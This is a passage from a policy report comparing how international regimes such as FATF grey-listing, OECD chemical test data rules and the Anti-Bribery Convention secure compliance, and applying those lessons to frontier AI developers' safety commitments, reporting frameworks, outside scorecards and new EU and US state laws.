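Two later studies of wider capital flows do find a fall. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 using lasso, a technique that picks the most relevant controls from a long list. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, combined a related technique with a close look at the dates on which FATF published its lists, to try to separate the effect of the formal listing from earlier reactions to bad news.

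| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, 10 listed countries | Down about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same, 47 listed countries, no controls | No reliable effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

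In a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, quarterly inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower by Kida and Paetzold's estimate and $325 million to $650 million lower by Lagarda and Verastegui's newer one. The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately exclude what investors did before the formal listing. Kida and Paetzold found that domestic investors were already moving money abroad a few quarters before the listing, and that inflows fell sharply at the listing but then began to recover.

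Lagarda and Verastegui also found that inflows regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after a country left the list. A bank that has closed an account must pay to check the customer again before reopening it, so it may leave the account closed. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. A 2016 study of payment records by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which both papers cite, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad.

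FATF's original blacklist of 2000 also seems to have harmed the economies of some listed countries. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared listed countries with a weighted mixture of similar unlisted ones, and found significantly lower GDP per person in some of the listed countries. News of a large money-laundering scandal had no such effect.

There are also exceptions. *PH exits FATF grey list*, by the Philippine research group IBON, reports that the United Arab Emirates attracted high levels of foreign investment during its two years on the grey list, and that Panama kept and expanded its banking relationships over four years. Banks can now buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, which are much more informative than a list of countries. Banks may also find a large, profitable financial centre worth the extra checks.

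Listing probably costs many developing countries money, but less predictably than governments seem to assume. Governments that fear a loss may reform even if the loss would have been small. Türkiye resisted the Working Group on Bribery for two decades, but after FATF grey-listed it in October 2021, the government made removal from the list an economic priority and achieved it in June 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates FATF's influence, since a government may be happier to adopt new powers against terrorist financing than to prosecute its own exporters.

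### What kind of compliance does the list produce?

Countries can leave the grey list by passing laws and hiring inspectors. Outsiders can check those steps much more easily than they can check whether money laundering has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that their results concern capital flows and don't show whether crime fell. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, with economic costs. A small country may use scarce skilled staff to prepare for reviews even when its banks handle very little criminal money.

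The burden also does not fall where the risk is greatest. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, to see which would ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the international rules more often than firms in OECD countries such as the United States. Yet most grey-listed countries have been developing ones. FATF responded in 2024 by prioritising its own members, high-income countries and countries with larger financial sectors. It will normally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk. This should reduce the burden on developing countries in the current round of reviews, which runs until about 2031.

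Charities also complain about one of the 40 Recommendations, on the abuse of non-profit organisations by terrorists, because some governments have used it to justify controls on groups they dislike. In December 2020 the Turkish parliament passed a law, presented as meeting FATF standards, that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials under investigation for terrorism offences. FATF has since rewritten its guidance to say that governments should act only where there is a real risk. Banks can also hurt charities by refusing to send money to dangerous places. When FATF asked for closer checks on Myanmar, it told governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or personal remittances (Hello Banker, *FATF issues updated list of high risk and monitored jurisdictions*, 2025), but banks can still decline transfers that lose them money.

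### Chemical tests: a review that pays

Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, regulators usually want evidence about risks such as cancer and harm to fish. If each country insists on its own tests, the company repeats them for every market, and more laboratory animals die. If a chemical needs €1 million of tests, testing it separately for five countries would cost €5 million, and regulators would learn very little from the four repeats.

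In 1981 the OECD Council adopted a binding Decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. A government must accept chemical safety data from another country if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and principles of Good Laboratory Practice, as the outline *Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains. The Test Guidelines describe how to run each kind of experiment. Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory plans, records and stores its work, so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. Governments still decide how to interpret the data and whether to ban a chemical that another country allows.

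The system depends on regulators trusting foreign laboratories. They had good reason to be wary, because in the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated results on many products. A second act of the Council, in 1989, set out how governments should check laboratories and recognise one another's checks. Each country runs a monitoring programme that inspects its own laboratories. About once every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries visits the programme, watches its staff inspect a laboratory and reports to a working party of all the governments. If the programme is inadequate, the other governments have grounds to stop accepting data from that country.

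A country that passes gains access to the other participants' markets. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries now take part, according to the OECD. A country from outside the OECD first accepts data from the others, who have to accept its data only after it passes an inspection. Its testing laboratories want foreign customers, so they have a reason to press for a proper national programme, much as banks press for reform in a grey-listed country. The inspectors also have a stake in the result, because their own regulators will rely on the data.

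The OECD estimates that its chemicals work saves governments and industry about €309 million a year, 75 per cent more than its previous estimate (*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management Highlights*). The full study, *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), puts the earlier figure at about €177 million after deducting the cost of taking part, based on data from 2006 to 2008. Some OECD web pages credit the whole €309 million to Mutual Acceptance of Data, but the full study counts savings from the entire chemicals programme, which also includes shared assessments. The OECD made the estimate itself and has an interest in a large number. Even so, the estimated savings are small beside worldwide chemical sales, which run to trillions of euros a year.

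If a country inspects its laboratories poorly, other countries need not accept its test data, and its companies pay for new tests. Nobody has to prove that the government behaved badly. The same arrangement would be hard to build for bribery, where a company can gain more by breaking the rule than by belonging to the group. The testing system also has some influence on outsiders. China has a large chemical industry but does not take part, so some Chinese laboratories have asked European authorities to inspect them in order to sell their tests abroad.

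## Which features made the difference?

Some Chinese laboratories volunteered for inspection under OECD testing rules, although those rules do not bind China. Many parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention, which is binding, have reported no sanctions. Whether rules are legally binding explains little of this difference, so other features must explain more. The table compares nine regimes, four of which achieved little or were of doubtful benefit. Its entries simplify records that are mixed.

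| Regime | Who supplies the facts | Can the party block the judgement? | Precision of the standard | Powerful backer | Penalty from outside | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Bribery Convention (binding) | Visiting examiners, campaigners, court files | No | Clear on passing laws, vague on using them | United States, less since 2025 | American prosecution of companies | Less bribery by companies from enforcing countries, more by outsiders |
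| Tax transparency since 2009 (backed by treaties) | Reviewers and treaty partners | Not alone | High | G20, United States | EU tax measures, World Bank limits | Yes, though some money moved elsewhere |
| FATF (not binding) | Visiting reviewers | Not alone | Detailed | G7 | Banks' checks and closed accounts | New laws, effect on crime unknown |
| Chemical test data (binding) | Visiting inspectors | Others can refuse its data | Very high | No single one | Lost customers for tests | Yes, fewer repeated tests |
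| Export credits (informal, tied to WTO law) | Members' notices, WTO panels | Only since WTO appeals stalled in 2019 | Numerical | Main exporting countries | Authorised retaliation | Brazil rewrote its scheme |
| Campaign against tax havens, 1998–2002 (not binding) | The OECD and the havens | No | Shifting | United States, until 2001 | Threats only | Little |
| Minerals guidance (voluntary, then law) | Companies and auditors | No, but US officials eased off | Clear steps | US Congress at first | Liability for misleading reports | More reporting, no fall in violence |
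| NCP complaints (voluntary for companies) | Complainants and the company | No, but most NCPs make no determination | Broad | No consistent one | Lost export support in a few countries | Rarely |
| AI Principles (not binding) | Governments' own survey answers | Nobody judges single countries | Broad | No consistent one | None | Unclear |

### Three theories of compliance

Scholars disagree about why governments break their promises, and their theories emphasise different columns of the table. Enforcement theory assumes that governments weigh what they would gain or lose by complying, so they comply when others are likely to notice a breach and penalise it. On this view, the facts and the penalty matter most.

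Management theory, by contrast, assumes that governments usually mean to keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that a government spends years shaping a treaty to suit its interests, its officials then follow the rule by routine, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to win over colleagues. When a government does fall short, they usually blame an ambiguous text, a lack of capacity, or social and economic change. They recommend clearer rules, practical help and more openness rather than sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

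Chayes and Chayes present the general tendency to comply as a working assumption, because they think nobody can measure it. For example, they ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

The third theory is that officials come to accept a rule as right by working with people who already do. The Working Group on Bribery shows some sign of this, as members told a new party's uncooperative delegates that "this is not how we do things here".

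The bribery record gives some support to each theory, but the most to enforcement. Delegates absorbed the group's values, but often could not pass them on to their ministers. Many countries lacked investigators, as management theory predicts, but the shortage often reflected a government's priorities. None of the delegates interviewed found their obligations unclear. Management theory also fits badly with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution. Its text was clear, the parties had enough time, and statistical tests found no positive effect of political capacity on compliance.

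### What high compliance can hide

The best-known objection to management theory concerns its evidence. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments keep most agreements with little enforcement. They compare the inference that enforcement is unnecessary to the reasoning of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose their commitments, and they rarely negotiate treaties that they expect to break.

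The missing measure is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. They show why depth matters with a model of two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Suppose a country that cheats gains *g* at once, after which its partner restores high tariffs for *T* periods, costing the cheat *l* in each. Future losses count slightly less than present ones, by a factor of 0.95 per period. Cheating does not pay if

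*g* ≤ *l* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ).

The bracket is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for permanent punishment. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation *g* grows faster than the loss *l*, so the punishment has to last longer. A cut of 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The Anti-Bribery Convention fits this argument well. All 46 parties passed a law against foreign bribery, which annoys few voters and costs little. Far fewer regularly prosecuted their own exporters, which can lead to lost jobs and contracts. Most adherents to the AI Principles have written national AI strategies, but that may also have been an easy step. High compliance with the chemical testing rules is unsurprising too, because a government saves money by accepting foreign data and so has little temptation to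 cheat.

The argument has weaknesses. Measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues concede that arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without providing for punishment, though they doubt how much this shows, because the Soviet political system was disappearing. They also accept that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. The 2008 financial crisis was one such change, because it turned voters against tax havens.

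One possible solution is to admit only countries that will rarely need to break the rules, and then set a higher standard. The Convention began roughly this way, among rich exporters. The drawback of that choice is the leakage that Crippa and colleagues measured.

### Why governments choose soft law

Governments often choose a weak instrument on purpose. Fully hard law is precise and legally binding, and a third party can interpret and apply it. Soft law relaxes at least one of these features. It is quicker to agree, restricts governments less, leaves room for changes while the right rule is still unknown, and helps governments with different aims to compromise. These are respectable reasons for the OECD to have begun with a Recommendation on AI, and for its members to have begun with one on foreign bribery in 1994.

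But governments also lose less by breaking soft law. According to Guzman (2003), they lose more by violating an agreement if it is binding, if it requires them to settle disputes, or if it is monitored. Governments still often do without these tools. One explanation, from Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010), is that they want to avoid the losses that sanctions cause. If France taxes payments to a haven, for example, French companies that do honest business there suffer as well.

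This helps to explain which penalties lasted. A New York bank that closes an unprofitable account after a FATF listing saves money. The US Treasury collected the fines from foreign companies that paid bribes. A regulator that refuses unreliable test data protects its own public. None of them had to sacrifice anything for the regime. The "defensive measures" of 1998 did require governments to act together and accept some loss, and governments hardly tried. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about sanctions that governments have to organise jointly, but their argument applies much less to a penalty that somebody already has a reason to impose. Downs and colleagues, who disagree with them on most points, also suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised.

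Groups outside government also help decide how binding a law should be. *Values and Interests* (Abbott and Snidal, 2002) explains the legalisation of anti-corruption rules through the interaction between actors motivated by values and actors motivated by interests. Transparency International wanted to end bribery because it does harm, and American exporters wanted their rivals to obey the same law. Either group might have failed alone. Their alliance also complicates any comparison between binding and voluntary regimes, because such support may produce both a treaty and better conduct.

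### What nine cases can prove

Comparing nine regimes cannot establish which features made the difference. Even if each of the nine features discussed below were simply present or absent, there would be 512 possible combinations, and the table can include at most nine of them. The regimes are also well known partly because something dramatic happened to them, so they may not be typical. They are not independent either, since the United States backed several and OECD staff worked on most.

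Changes within one regime are better evidence, because the subject and many of the participants stay the same. The tax campaign failed in 2002 and succeeded after 2009. Companies responded to the Working Group's Phase 3 but not detectably to Phase 2. Even here, several things changed at once. With those limits, this is how the features rank by the strength of the evidence that they made a difference:

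1. A penalty from outside
2. A judgement the party cannot veto
3. A precise standard
4. A powerful state that wants the rule
5. Access for outsiders
6. Publication
7. Repetition
8. Legally binding form
9. An independent secretariat

An outside penalty comes first because every regime in the table that clearly changed conduct had one, and because the tax havens changed when the threat became credible. International rules on oil pollution from tankers, a case Downs and colleagues take from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, also support this. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance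 became almost perfect.

A penalty can still put pressure on the wrong people. American fines frightened companies, but there is no reliable evidence that they made passive governments prosecute. A FATF listing, by contrast, hurts a country's largest banks, which have influence with the finance minister. The minerals law did worse than the fines, since it helped to drive buyers out of the region. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* raises the further risk that coercion could crowd out voluntary compliance between states, as some studies suggest it does in private contracts. Nothing in the OECD record clearly shows this, but few researchers have looked for it there.

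No regime with strong results let the reviewed party veto the judgement on itself. Barring a veto was not enough, though, since failures such as Türkiye's two decades of bad reviews also occurred without one. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, either side in a dispute could block a panel's report, and members authorised retaliation only once. From 1995, under the WTO, a report stood unless every member rejected it. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the WTO's deeper commitments without this change. But between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened its own retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT. A determined outsider could therefore apply pressure despite the veto, which is why barring the veto ranks below the penalty.

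Precise obligations make a breach easier to prove. Brewster's *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* contrasts bribery with tariffs. A government sets its own tariffs and publishes them, so other governments can check them. Bribery is a private act that a government has to find and prosecute, and the Convention does not specify how much money or staff it must devote to this. A delegate may know that a case deserves investigation, but other governments cannot show that dropping it broke the treaty. Transparency International's ratings do not solve this problem because they do not correspond to the treaty's legal obligations.

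The tanker rules became more precise and gained a stronger penalty at the same time, so we cannot tell from them which change mattered more. Precision also has a drawback, since a party can meet an exact target without serving the rule's purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention fully respected their quotas, but the whale population collapsed because the quotas were too high. Havens that signed tax agreements with Greenland in 2009 exploited the same weakness.

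A powerful state matters mostly because it can supply the penalty. American support did little for the first tax campaign because it came without a credible threat. A powerful backer is useful for starting a regime, but not every regime needs one. Canada, a middle-sized economy, got Brazil to change its position because WTO law authorised Canadian retaliation, and the chemical system needed no dominant government.

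The evidence that access for outsiders made a difference comes mainly from single episodes, such as the campaigners' lawsuit over BAE. Outsiders start almost every NCP complaint, yet few of those complaints bring a remedy. Outsiders can provide better information for a judgement without giving that judgement serious consequences.

Publication matters most when private firms impose the penalty, because a bank, for example, has to see a list before it can act on it. It matters less when other governments impose it, because they can learn of a breach in private, as members of the export credit Arrangement do from one another's notices. Even when NCPs publish their findings, many companies carry on much as before.

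The argument that repetition mattered rests on the difference between Phase 2 and Phase 3, but the two rounds differed in more than their order. Türkiye's case shows that repetition alone can achieve little. Repetition may still be a precondition for other pressure, since punishment in the tariff model works only because the two countries expect to deal with each other again.

Being legally binding was one of the less important features, because governments obeyed the non-binding FATF standards more readily than many of them enforced the binding bribery treaty. The UN Convention against Corruption is also binding, but its reviews do not examine whether governments bring cases. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Expansion of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* considers the OECD treaty far more effective and reports that well-informed people mainly credit its peer review, but warns that the treaty's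 own effect is hard to isolate. Law did help in particular disputes. Without Article 5, the BAE examiners would have had no agreed text to quote against ministers. Some of the most effective penalties, such as WTO retaliation and American fines, were imposed under law even where the OECD standard behind them was not binding.

An independent secretariat comes last because there is no case without one to compare. OECD staff served the AI Principles and the failed tax campaign as well as the Convention, so their presence cannot explain why the results differed. An independent secretariat may still have been necessary in all three cases. To find out, researchers would need to study a similar regime whose staff took instructions from the governments under review.

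## What have frontier AI developers promised, and who checks?

Frontier AI developers made their main safety promises themselves, whereas the regimes described so far bind governments or hold companies to standards that governments wrote. On 21 May 2024, at a summit run by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). By February 2025, the UK government had added more companies to the list, including the chip designer Nvidia.

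### What the companies agreed in Seoul

The commitments run to eight numbered paragraphs, which a database of AI policy documents reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four contain the main promises. Each company will:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
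3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

If a company decides that none of its models may help a person with basic training make a dangerous virus, and its tests suggest that a new model could, it must add safeguards and hold the model back if they are not good enough. But the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. Under the commitments, companies should seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and explain how outsiders take part in checking their work, "if at all". A company may also keep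 information private if it judges that publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

The commitments do badly on the four questions about enforcement. The developer holds the facts, there is no judge, and a broken promise carries no penalty. But the commitments are more specific than the OECD's AI Principles. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which would at least give an outside examiner something to test.

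### What became of the frameworks

Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, setting out its thresholds and procedures, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Ten were original signatories, and Nvidia and the start-up Magic signed later. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework by mid-2026. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company appears to have faced any penalty for missing the deadline.

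Companies have since strengthened their frameworks in some ways and weakened them in others. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

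The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They add that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

The companies argue that a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because American exporters made the same one about bribery. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three said this depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. The Anti-Bribery Convention solved a similar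 problem by taking effect only once enough of the largest exporters had ratified it. The AI proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Uncertain wording led to a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Released in February 2026, it was the first model the company had classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, argued in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this classification. OpenAI held that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Seoul commitments don't designate anyone to decide which reading is right.

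### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD runs a reporting system for a second set of promises. In 2023 the G7 governments, under Japan's presidency, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly on a model's limits and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

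The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Most were open-ended, and answers could be any length. The questions covered topics such as how an organisation tests for risk, what it does after a security incident and who inside it is responsible. Nineteen organisations had reported by late April 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and found them hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote as AI developers and six as users of systems built by others, while the rest combined the two or took another approach. The researchers also collected 110 survey responses and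 recommended a clearer purpose and stronger verification. A University of Tokyo team had earlier suggested ranking or scoring the reports, but the idea met objections.

The OECD launched Version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). By 30 November, the OECD had received 35 reports, bringing the total for both rounds to 60, including repeat reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported again, and Cohere reported for the first time. Amazon and Mistral had pledged to report, but neither had a 2026 report listed.

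The OECD has not yet completed its main analysis of the new reports. The original cut-off for reports was 1 September 2026, but the study will now include those that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Its staff have published early findings from 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those reported specific ways of identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight described assessing an agent together with the tools, data and systems it can reach. This wider assessment matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a company's payment system.

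Nobody verifies what the companies report. The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before it publishes them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD staff who run the AI reports only publish and count what companies tell them, unlike their colleagues on the bribery reviews. Tick-box questions make the answers easier to count, but false answers are counted along with true ones.

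The reports still have some use. A company that has stated publicly how it tests its models gives employees, journalists and customers a specific claim to contradict. OECD interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants found that companies wrote for several audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. The work also overlaps with European law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the French research group CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the new questions touch on EU requirements. Of those, 58 per cent match the requirements strongly or partly, so fewer than half of all the new questions match even partly.

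### How outsiders have scored the companies

Governments have not graded the promises, so campaigners and researchers have. The newest results came from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven independent experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

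| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

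"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The grades measure much besides promises. Some indicators concern signing up to the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima reports and the EU code, but others cover privacy, military work and performance on safety benchmarks. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could therefore keep every promise and still get a poor grade. The rankings are more useful for checking the institute's specific findings, such as the weakened pause pledges, than for measuring compliance.

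Stelling and colleagues, of the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed only the written frameworks. They scored all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

Most AI developers could score much higher by adopting practices that others already use, even if nobody yet knows how to manage AI risk as well as airlines manage theirs. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of those practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The widest gap was in governance, where the combined best was 75 per cent and the median 20. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero,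 and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, though neither practice requires a scientific breakthrough.

The frameworks were also vague where the Seoul text called for something testable. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe". Companies qualified many important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider". The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that.

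Earlier studies used easier tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, the average was 52 per cent, and the average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. The study counted only behaviour that companies had disclosed, so the 17 per cent may partly reflect firms' reluctance to describe their security. Before that, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, measured companies against 42 safety policies on a British government list, and none met more than 82 per cent of them. Each study used a different test, and the 82 per cent is a maximum, so the fall from 82 to 52 to 18 per cent does not show that companies got worse.

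### What the law already requires

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Governments had begun to build one, though, and several laws now start from the companies' own frameworks, much as European due diligence laws started from the OECD's six steps.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, which requires them to send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act still binds Meta, which refused to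 sign the code.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and restrict its sale. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have objected to the cost of the evaluations and the risk to their trade secrets.

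Officials are still working out what the code requires in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. A provider must assign people to oversee risk, own it, monitor it and give assurance that the controls work. It must also give them enough money, staff, information and computing power. These are largely the governance arrangements that Stelling and colleagues found missing. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be.

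California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage the risks of models they use only internally. They must follow it and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This requirement makes the Seoul promise to explain changes a legal duty. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

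In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a breach of a precise framework is easier to prove. A cautious legal department will prefer "may consider" to "will". France's vigilance law lost its fine because its wording was vague, and in California companies decide for themselves how vaguely to word their duties. The maximum fine is also small compared with the EU's, which could reach $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

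**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US campaign group, covers similar proposals from states, Congress, the executive and industry. An audit would address the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, provided the auditor can see internal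 test results and does not depend on the developer for its next contract.

**The US federal government.** Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any intention to require licences. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic put them back on the market on 1 July. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

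A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned one official to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

### Does anyone outside the company decide?

The table applies the four questions to each arrangement. In the third column, "no" means only that the developer has no veto, because it can still challenge any official decision in court.

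| Arrangement | Who supplies the facts? | Can the developer block a judgement? | What does a bad judgement cost? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Developer | There is no judge | Criticism | More frameworks, weaker pause pledges |
| Hiroshima reports | Developer, unchecked | There is no judge | Nothing | Unknown |
| Outside scores | Public documents, surveys | No, but it can withhold facts | Reputation | Mixed |
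| EU AI Act and code | Developer; the AI Office can demand more | No | Up to 3% of turnover, limits on sale | Too early to tell |
| California's SB 53 | Developer, employees | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Fuller frameworks, perhaps |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors from 2028 | Untested | Untested | Not yet in force |
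| US federal access | Developer and government testers | No | Delay or withdrawal | Yes, on release dates |

The promise to publish had some effect. Only three companies had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and 12 had them by the end of 2025. Some of the later improvement is probably due more to the law, since the Future of Life Institute notes that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The pledge to stop weakened instead. Downs and colleagues' work would predict this difference, because a developer sacrifices little by publishing a document but can lose a large part of its market by holding back a finished model.

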